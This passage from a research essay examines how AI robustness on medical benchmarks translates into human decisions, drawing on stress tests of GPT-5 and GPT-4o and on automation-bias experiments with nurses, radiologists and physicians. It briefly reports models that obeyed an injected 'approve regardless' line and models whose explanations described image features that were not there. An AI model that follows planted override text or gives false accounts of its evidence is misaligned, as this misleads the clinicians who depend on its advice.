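Later work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), suggests that the pattern often reflects how the benchmark was built. They are concerned with spurious correlations, such as the 3 a.m. blood test that predicts deterioration at only one hospital. Suppose every hospital in a benchmark orders night-time tests only for patients its doctors are worried about. A model that relies on the time of the test will do well at each new hospital. Its score will look like robustness, although nobody has tested whether the model works without that cue.

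Salaudeen and Koyejo call such a benchmark misspecified. In a well-specified benchmark, a cue that helped in training stops helping, or misleads, in the test. Their theory predicts that accuracy on the line then disappears. Many of the image datasets they examined from WILDS and another collection, DomainBed, do show accuracy on the line and therefore overstate robustness to misleading cues. Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend choosing benchmarks without this pattern, and warn that an average over several datasets can hide the one on which a model fails.

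"Misspecified" is a little too broad. If staff on a hospital's new ward have the same habits as staff on the old one, a benchmark that leaves the cue in place may predict the model's accuracy there quite well, but it can't support the claim that the model would stay accurate if those habits changed.

Koyejo's medical example also shows why it matters which patients a model gets wrong. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model is right about patients whose doctors have already made the diagnosis and is likely to miss the untreated patients who need one. Its advice is nearly worthless for the first group, so its accuracy could look respectable even if it contributed almost nothing to the final decisions.

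### Five stress tests of medical models

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and its older GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. The questions came mainly from two sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA.

The first test removes the image. On the NEJM benchmark, GPT-5 lost 13 points and GPT-4o nearly 30, but on the JAMA benchmark both lost less than 4. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged JAMA mostly solvable from the text, so a small loss there is weak evidence that a model handles missing images well.

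In the second test, Gu and colleagues removed the image from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without it. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. The higher score is a bad sign, because the model had probably memorised published questions or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct.

The third test shuffles the answer options, and the fourth replaces the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The fifth uses 40 questions and swaps each image for one that makes a previously wrong option correct, so a model that reads the image should change its answer.

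| Test | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-5 fragility | GPT-4o fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, JAMA | 86.6% → 82.9% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 0.07 (with NEJM) | 0.12 (with NEJM) |
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.9% → 37.3% | | |
| 2. Image removed where essential | 66.3% → 37.7% | 46.3% → 3.4% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3. Options shuffled, no image | 37.7% → 32.0% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
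| 4. All wrong options irrelevant, no image | 37.7% → 20.0% | 3.4% → 2.3% | 0.17 (both versions) | 0.12 (both versions) |
| 4. All wrong options irrelevant, with image | 66.3% → 90.9% | 46.3% → 84.0% | | |
| 5. Image swapped | 83.3% → 51.7% | 36.7% → 41.7% | 0.32 | 0 |

The robustness score is 1 minus the average of five fragility values, each between 0 and 1. In tests 1, 3 and 5, fragility is the fall in accuracy, with 100 percentage points counting as 1. Test 1 weights the two question sets by size, and a gain counts as zero. In test 2, fragility is the amount by which accuracy without the image exceeds 20%, divided by the largest possible excess. Test 4 combines the fall without the image (weighted 0.5), the gain with the image (0.3) and the gain without the image when "Unknown" replaces one wrong option (0.2). Applying these formulas to the published accuracies gives robustness scores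 of 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o.

GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o on every altered input in the table, although GPT-4o has the better score. Gu and colleagues read their scores as evidence that newer models are increasingly brittle, but GPT-4o's accuracy falls little in some tests because it was already low. The formula for test 4 also penalises a model for doing better when the wrong options become absurd, as any competent doctor would. Comparing the falls in accuracy was enough to choose between models A and B only because they started from the same accuracy. When the starting points differ, a hospital also needs to know each model's accuracy on altered inputs.

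The fifth test raises the most doubt about whether these models use the image, but Gu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a "collapse". GPT-5 still gave the newly correct answer about half the time, well above chance. Gu and colleagues took the replacement images from a web search and concede that some may have been harder to read than the originals.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% in the second test because it usually refused to answer without the image, and the benchmark counts a refusal as an error. A refusal is a useful warning to a doctor whose image file has failed to load, whereas a guess looks just like an informed answer. The weighted-average formula for assisted accuracy doesn't account for refusals either, because it treats all advice as right or wrong.

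Gu and colleagues also examined the models' explanations but did not include them in the score. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image, and some wrong answers came with a plausible medical argument. Such an argument might well make an error harder to catch, but the study did not test this, because it did not ask anyone to decide a case after reading one.

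### Reworded instructions and hospital records

Users write part of a language model's input, so different wording can be an alteration of the input. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wording on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and on models derived from it. The test used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions.

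Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered another model's accuracy on cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) by 10.6 points. When the models had to request examinations and test results themselves, their average accuracy was 11 to 13 points lower than when they received all the information at the start.

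These models are now old. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) built a larger benchmark from the same hospital database, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. The larger models reached 82–88% accuracy while gathering the information themselves, but the small Qwen3.5 2B reached only 51.3%. The cases differ from those of Hager and colleagues, and high accuracy under one set of instructions doesn't show that newer models are no longer sensitive to wording. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which also uses records from this database, points to a related weakness in how models revise a judgment when the evidence about a patient changes.

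Time pressure could make this weakness worse. A nurse who has one minute instead of ten may type six words instead of the patient's history and leave out the medication. If the model is sensitive to such differences, the time limit both lowers a and changes how the nurse treats the advice. A test with carefully written prompts would miss the drop in a.

The product through which people use a model may also affect its results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared systems' answers to the same questions through the programming interface and the chatbot. Scores did not reliably carry over to the chatbot, so a benchmark result can fail to hold before any user has made a decision.

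### Emotional stories that left the models unmoved

Models are robust to some changes in their inputs. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories alter decisions that should follow fixed rules. In one of their nine scenarios, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680, so the correct decision is to deny. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. A third raises the credit score to 700, which makes approval the correct decision. Three of the scenarios concern emergency triage, where the rules use readings such as blood oxygen.

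Across eight models, the stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The models responded correctly to 82% of the changes in evidence, so they were not just repeating one answer. The effect was +1.0 points when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore the story, and +2.4 points when they also dropped the rules against using such stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The interval for that last result extends to +5.8 points, above the 3 points they treat as negligible.

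This is good evidence for decisions with a clear threshold, but weaker evidence for decisions that need judgment. In one ambiguous academic scenario, the shift was 8.2 points, although the interval included zero. The robustness also didn't extend to other kinds of text. Seven of the eight models followed a single added line telling them to approve regardless.

The main measure is the net shift, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the main experiment, only 2.9% of paired decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions. In a small pilot with stronger stories, Chun and Elkins report a net shift of 0.6 points but a flip rate of 43%. Unless something about the pairing explains the high flip rate, the pilot is poor evidence that the stronger stories had no effect.

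On a ward, the nurse hears the story too. Chun and Elkins cite effects of framing on people that are about a hundred times larger than the one they found in models, though these come from other studies with other tasks. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of patients whether or not a relative is in tears at the bedside. The nurse catches half of its errors in both cases, but keeps only 85% of its correct advice when the relative is there, instead of 95%. Assisted accuracy then falls from 90.5% to 81.5%. The AI has lost nothing and the decisions have lost 9 points, so loss does not transfer. (In practice, a relative's alarm may also carry information about the patient, which Chun and Elkins deliberately kept out of their stories.)

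### From the questions in the test to others like them

A model's score on one set of questions may not hold for another set, even if the questions haven't been altered. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those.

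The best estimate of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but the estimate is more uncertain for generalized accuracy because another selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

Chance can noticeably affect the results of small stress tests. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options on 175 questions, GPT-5 got 10 fewer right without images and 8 more right with them. They suggest that chance may explain the gain, but take the loss as a sign of shortcuts. Two other models got 7 and 11 fewer right without images, which gives the shortcut explanation some support, but a fourth model's score did not fall. The image-swap test had only 40 questions, so an accuracy of 52%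 has a margin of error of as much as 15 points in either direction.

Memorisation also makes the two quantities differ, since a model does better on questions it has seen than on new ones of the same kind. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Generalized accuracy covers more questions of the same kind, so it doesn't measure robustness. A good estimate for standard patient cases leaves altered cases untested. A hospital would need a second estimate for those, with its own margin of error.

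Keller and colleagues' statistical method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about the validity of arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A user could perhaps learn which table questions to check. Errors that come and go on the same question are much harder to learn, even if they are no more frequent.

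### What the tests leave out about the person

A test of the model alone can therefore estimate a and, if the testers publish results for each case, show which errors remain. Testers can go further by giving people the same cases. Hager and colleagues had four doctors diagnose 80 of the study's patients from the full information. The doctors' accuracy was about 90%, and the models' was 16 to 25 points lower. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis but fell well behind on cholecystitis and diverticulitis. Meditron diagnosed most of the cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" and didn't mention the inflammation.

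The comparison suggests that the doctors had the knowledge to correct many of the models' errors, but none of them saw a model's answer before deciding. "Gallstones" is close enough to the truth that a doctor might accept it in a hurry but not with more time. Hager and colleagues measured AI-alone accuracy and unaided accuracy, and neither q_c nor q_w can be calculated from those two measurements.

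The missing rates leave a wide range of possible results. Model B is correct for 85% of altered patients. If nurses accept between 85% and 95% of its correct advice and catch between 10% and 60% of its errors, assisted accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 90%. Testing model B on thousands more patients would make the 85% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

Research on deliberate attacks has paid little attention to human factors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, started from a public list of 9,275 papers published between 2021 and 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. They kept the 5,719 papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "human", "trust" and "behavior". They then used software to compare the meaning of each abstract with descriptions of six topics, including trust in AI and effects on decisions,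 and checked the matches by hand. They judged that only 9 papers, about 0.1% of the original list, dealt meaningfully with human factors.

The count of nine papers is probably too low, because the software could discard a paper whose abstract barely mentioned its experiment with people, and the list covers only one online archive. Fan and colleagues record no relevant paper for 2021, yet they cite a study from that year in which both people and machines read manipulated diagnostic images. Even ten times as many papers would be only 1% of the list, and none of the nine fell under effects on decision-making or systems with a person in the loop.

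## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure q_w only by giving people wrong advice and recording what they decide. Several research teams have done this with nurses, radiologists, doctors and online workers. Wrong advice made decisions worse in nearly every group of participants, but by very different amounts. Those differences matter for predicting whether people would catch the errors that a more robust model still makes.

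### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran the experiment closest to the nurse's situation on the ward, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases from intensive care. Each case showed the patient's details, vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, the screen also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Participants then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10.

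*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by the researchers, gives their main result. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages are changes in how well participants' concern ratings separated emergency patients from the others, not percentages of patients. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. As an invented example, suppose that average concern without AI is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% deterioration closes it, so participants worry equally about both groups. A 120% deterioration makes it −0.6 points, so participants worry more about the non-emergency patients.

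We can't calculate q_w from these figures because participants never had to decide whether to call the team. A nurse who calls at a concern of 6 or more would still call if their concern dropped from 9 to 7, but would miss an emergency if it dropped from 7 to 5. The figures also describe the two extremes of AI performance, so the average effect depends on how often each occurs. As a rough guide, if every prediction were at one extreme or the other, and the effects were at their midpoints (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), the losses would cancel the gains once about 36% of predictions were misleading.

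According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses handled easily without it. When its prediction was misleading, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, although testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would lead one to expect nurses to catch these errors. The doctors in the study by Hager and colleagues, who knew enough to correct many of the models' diagnoses, might therefore not have done so after seeing those diagnoses.

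People's performance collapsed even when the annotations on the screen did not support the AI's prediction. Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) likewise reports that explanations did not consistently offset poor AI performance. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

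The researchers infer that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants could not reliably tell when it was wrong. On this account, they were not being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. This explanation is harder to establish than the effect itself, but if it is right, giving the nurse more time would not be enough to raise q_w.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

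Nursing students may be easier to mislead than specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

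| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion (q_c) | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion (q_w) | Pass-through rate (q_c − q_w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

The three groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points after correct suggestions, but by almost 26 points after wrong ones. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would therefore conclude that experience hardly matters. If these rates held, a fall in AI accuracy from 90% to 70% would lower final accuracy by 12 points for the inexperienced radiologists and about 7 points for the very experienced ones.

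The run of ten correct suggestions also resembles what happens when people use a familiar model in a new setting. They have learned to trust it on cases it handles well, and they carry that trust over to cases it handles badly.

The difference between q_c and q_w would overstate the influence of the advice if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, avoids this problem because the same readers judged the same scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and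 stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

The last result comes from only 30 readings per group, so it can't show that very experienced readers are immune to wrong advice, and the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment clearly were not. But both experiments suggest that experience raises q_w. This seems to conflict with the nursing researchers' claim that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. Skill at reading one kind of image may protect people better than years in the profession do.

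### Doctors with a chatbot that makes deliberate errors

Doctors can often choose whether to ask a language model for advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial in which physicians had this choice in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult text recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

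In AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), reviewers scored physicians' answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

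The 76.1% includes the three cases with no planted error, so it is not q_w. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the overall gap of 14.4 points came entirely from the other three, where the gap was 28.8 points. Accuracy on wrong advice was then about 62%, assuming the six cases were equally hard. This is only roughly a share of correct decisions, because a reasonable but imperfect diagnosis earned partial credit. The figure may be lower for physicians who read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

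Every physician in the trial had taken the course and had access to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell well below its starting level when the AI was wrong. According to the review, correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this must refer to odds unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without support.

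A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tried to help physicians identify wrong recommendations. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

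The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light is more likely to have raised q_w without lowering q_c, because physicians can use it to judge which recommendations to suspect. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can at best help them judge how often to be suspicious. The traffic light would be less useful on altered inputs if the models that produced its rating made the same mistakes as the adviser.

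### Whether it helps to judge first

Asking people to decide before they see the advice might also protect them from wrong advice, since a person who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using a fictitious AI that assessed whether defendants were guilty. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants saw its assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment and confirming or changing it.

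In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The advantage of judging first shrank once that group saw the assessment. Only 43% of them gave a correct final answer, compared with 34% of the other group when they confirmed or changed the assessment, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The AI always gave either a high or a low probability of guilt, but participants could also choose "medium", which counted as incorrect. Of the 150 participants, only 25 ended up with the AI's wrong answer and 58 with the right one, which leaves 67 who chose "medium". A measure of overreliance that counted only people who accepted the wrong answer would miss this largest group. On the ward, the equivalent might be a nurse who distrusts a low score but only plans to come back in fifteen minutes, even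 though the patient needs the team immediately.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements to make the AI's errors obvious. People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment again gave more accurate initial judgments. When the statements pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the wrong assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage disappeared once everyone had seen the advice, and only 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

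In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's correct assessments were right in both of these easy cases, compared with 35% of those who had not. The second experiment found no significant difference. Correct advice adds little when people can solve a case alone, but wrong advice can still mislead them.

Two earlier studies that Agudo and colleagues summarise give more support to judging before seeing advice. In one, by Buçinca and others, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice did better and followed it less often, although it still biased them somewhat. In the other, Green and Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People who made estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate.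 But that result averages over the algorithm's correct and wrong estimates, so it could reflect a higher q_c, a higher q_w or both.

The wording of the final step might explain part of the disagreement. In both experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first still finished by confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, which made its answer the default. Having them confirm or modify their own answer might have worked better. The evidence so far that judging first raises q_w is mixed.

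### Cases that are unfamiliar to the model

In all of these experiments, people received wrong advice on fairly ordinary cases. Robustness concerns unfamiliar cases, where the model makes more errors and the person may notice that something is different. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people working with AI on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Researchers can create unfamiliar cases by, for example, training a model on older defendants and then having it assess younger ones. Liu and colleagues used two datasets about whether defendants would reoffend, and a third in which people identified someone's profession from a short biography.

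On familiar cases, people helped by the AI tended to be less accurate than the AI alone in all three datasets. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, where people helped by the AI sometimes predicted reoffending slightly better than the AI alone.

The steady nurse, who accepted 90% of the AI's correct advice and corrected half of its wrong advice, was 4 points less accurate than the AI on standard patients and, with model A, 8 points more accurate on altered ones. The nurse behaved the same way with both groups, so the gap changed only because the AI made more errors for the nurse to correct. The change doesn't mean that the AI was more useful on unfamiliar cases or that people were more alert.

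The better evidence is how often people agreed with wrong predictions. When predicting reoffending, they did so less often on unfamiliar cases. Because there were only two possible answers, q_w was therefore higher, meaning that people caught a larger share of the AI's errors. But in the biography task, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people have more intuitions about professions than about reoffending. These intuitions seem to have done harm on familiar biographies, where people overruled an AI that was usually right.

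A study by Chiang and Yin, also from 2021, seems to contradict the reoffending result. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* and call it surprising that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, where it was worse. The steady nurse would agree with the AI less often when it is less accurate, because more of its advice is wrong. In a decision with two options, this nurse agrees with the AI on 86% of patients when it is 90% accurate, and on 78% when it is 70% accurate. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, people must have become more willing to accept correct advice, wrong advice or both. The finding therefore suggests a lower q_w, although a figure for reliance alone can't prove it.

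The two studies may still be compatible. The biography task produced the same pattern as Chiang and Yin's study, so the effect of unfamiliar cases varied between tasks even within Liu and colleagues' work. This may be because a case can be unfamiliar to the model, to the person or to both. A model trained on older defendants is less accurate on younger ones, but the person's own judgment doesn't get worse, because most people know at least as much about younger defendants. If patients come from a specialty unfamiliar to both a nurse and the model, the nurse loses confidence just when the model becomes less accurate, and so has more reason to defer to it.

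Feedback would also matter, because people who learn after each case whether the AI was right can notice that it has become less accurate. Without feedback, they can only notice that they disagree with the AI more often, and they may blame themselves.

Telling people about the model's accuracy has had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and were told that the program was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even though they knew that the system was unreliable. The first group may have been less easily swayed because they made their own predictions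 before seeing the computer's. A warning that model A is only 70% accurate on altered patients might therefore not make the nurse check its scores more carefully.

People sometimes disagree with the AI when it is right. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. These participants found the AI's help more useful, but they were no more accurate. When predicting reoffending, they were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

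### Obvious errors and plausible errors

An error is obvious if a person who looks at the case can easily see that the advice doesn't fit. An error is plausible if the evidence seems to support the advice, or if checking the advice takes more knowledge than the person has or more effort than they can give.

Wrong advice makes people's judgments somewhat worse even when the error is obvious. In the second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the witness statements all clearly pointed one way, but the wrong assessment still moved people's average judgment by about 10 points out of 100. The averages stayed on the correct side of 50, so the advice made people less sure but did not reverse the typical verdict. The nursing experiment found much more harm on cases that nurses found easy without advice. Its participants had to weigh many vital signs and test results. It is harder to be certain from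 these that a percentage on the screen is wrong than to notice that five witnesses contradict it.

The false alarms in the aneurysm experiment were more plausible. In one, the AI had marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small vessel branches off, and in another, an artery that splits and rejoins. Both are normal variations that can look like an aneurysm, so checking the marked spot may not have shown an inexperienced reader that the AI was wrong. Very experienced readers, who could presumably recognise these variations, rated the scans as they had without AI.

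Checking the image can even increase a person's confidence in a plausible error. In a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised by Wharton Human AI Research, people double-counted evidence they shared with the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and a shadow on the image triples the odds. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. If the AI has reacted to the same shadow and the radiologist treats its warning as new evidence of equal strength, the odds triple again to 9:4, or 69%. If an altered input has produced a false shadow, it misleads the radiologist both directly and through the AI's warning.

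Other, less direct evidence is consistent with this. The review of imaging tools cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review of medical education reports that people defer to the AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Fluent language could make this worse if it makes an argument seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

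None of the experiments described here compared obvious and plausible errors on the same cases. Agudo and colleagues come closest, because their second experiment removed the ambiguous statements in their first. But they also changed the number of cases, the participants and the scale for first judgments. The final decisions are also hard to compare, because the first experiment had one case with wrong advice, and for the second they counted the people who were right on all three. If 30% of people were right on all three, average accuracy per case could be anything from 30% to 77%. So there is reason to think that people catch fewer plausible errors than obvious ones, but these experiments don't provide a good estimate of the difference.

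### The errors that a more robust model still makes

If a more robust model mainly avoids obvious errors, q_w should fall. These experiments can't show whether this happens, because none gave people advice from both a less robust and a more robust model on the same altered cases. But the rates they measured are enough to calculate how much q_w would have to fall to cancel the benefit of the more robust model.

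Suppose that the radiologists in the mammogram experiment used models A and B, which are right about 70% and 85% of altered cases.

| Radiologists | Model A | Model B, same rates | Model B, no errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 70.7% | 67.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 72.8% | 69.1% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 76.8% | 70.0% |

The less experienced groups would make better decisions with model B even if they caught none of its errors, because they catch so few of model A's. Very experienced radiologists would do worse with model B only if their q_w fell from 45.5% to below about 9%.

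The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let s be the proportional reduction in errors between the two models, which is one half for A and B. If q_c stays the same, the more robust model gives better decisions however plausible its remaining errors are, as long as

q_w < s·q_c

where q_w is the rate with the less robust model. The less experienced radiologists meet this condition, whereas the very experienced ones narrowly miss it (45.5% against 41.2%). The physicians with the chatbot miss it by more. At the rough estimate of 62% for q_w and 90.5% for q_c, model B's advantage would disappear if their q_w fell to about 33%. The people who are best at catching errors are therefore the ones for whom the kind of error matters most.

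A hospital that only needs to know which model to buy can probably rely on the benchmark ranking if its staff follow most wrong advice, unless q_c falls. For the inexperienced radiologists, q_c would have to drop from 79.7% to about 69% to cancel model B's advantage. The size of that advantage is much less certain. For the very experienced group, it is 5.5 points if their rates stay the same and slightly negative if they catch none of the wrong advice.

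### Planted errors and real ones

One objection is that the advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than it is in practice, and that a product with such a high error rate might never reach a hospital. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, a third of the criminal cases, and half the cases seen by physicians who were given flawed recommendations.

The objection is right about the average results. If suggestions were wrong for 30% of mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would rate 61.7% of all mammograms correctly, 18 percentage points fewer than if every suggestion were correct. If suggestions were wrong for 5%, the loss would be only 3 points. Likewise, a hospital can learn little from the 14-point difference between the physicians about the harm to expect from a chatbot that is rarely wrong. But evaluators can combine q_c and q_w with whatever error rate they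 expect, and high error rates are realistic for altered inputs. Model A's 30% error rate is invented, but GPT-5 was wrong on nearly half of the questions in the image-swap test.

It is harder to know whether frequent errors change q_w itself. They might make people more suspicious, in which case people would catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where errors are rarer. Cachon's argument that people put less effort into checking a reliable AI gives some support to this. But participants in an experiment have no real patient to protect, so they may check less carefully than at work. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a real model's errors, and adjusting for frequency cannot correct for that difference.

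Agudo and colleagues modelled their fictitious AI on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. In their first experiment, 16.7% of participants accepted the wrong assessment. Officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the officials' agreement includes correct assessments, but they don't suggest that people defer more readily in the laboratory than in practice.

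## Experiments that limit the time to decide

The physicians who received flawed chatbot advice had 75 minutes for six cases, whereas the nurse has a few minutes for each patient. Having less time to check the advice should make the AI's errors harder to catch. But people in a hurry may also ignore the advice and go with their first impression, which would reduce both the harm from the AI's errors and the benefit of its correct advice. Experiments have found both effects, and some have found neither.

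### Two seconds to compare two faces

Checking a passport photograph against a traveller's face is a common task with a time limit, and facial recognition systems now often assist with it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested a version of this task with 129 members of a US online panel. Each participant saw 78 pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. A pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one without seeing the faces again. They had no time limit for responding. The system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs, as the instructions stated.

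A real algorithm had solved every pair correctly, and Hua and colleagues created the system's errors by reversing its answer on six of them, so that each participant saw two errors at each viewing time. They chose pairs on which the algorithm had come closest to a wrong answer, the ones a real system would be most likely to get wrong.

Accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. The table breaks this down by viewing time. (The first and last columns of percentages are calculated from the published averages.)

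| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 42% |

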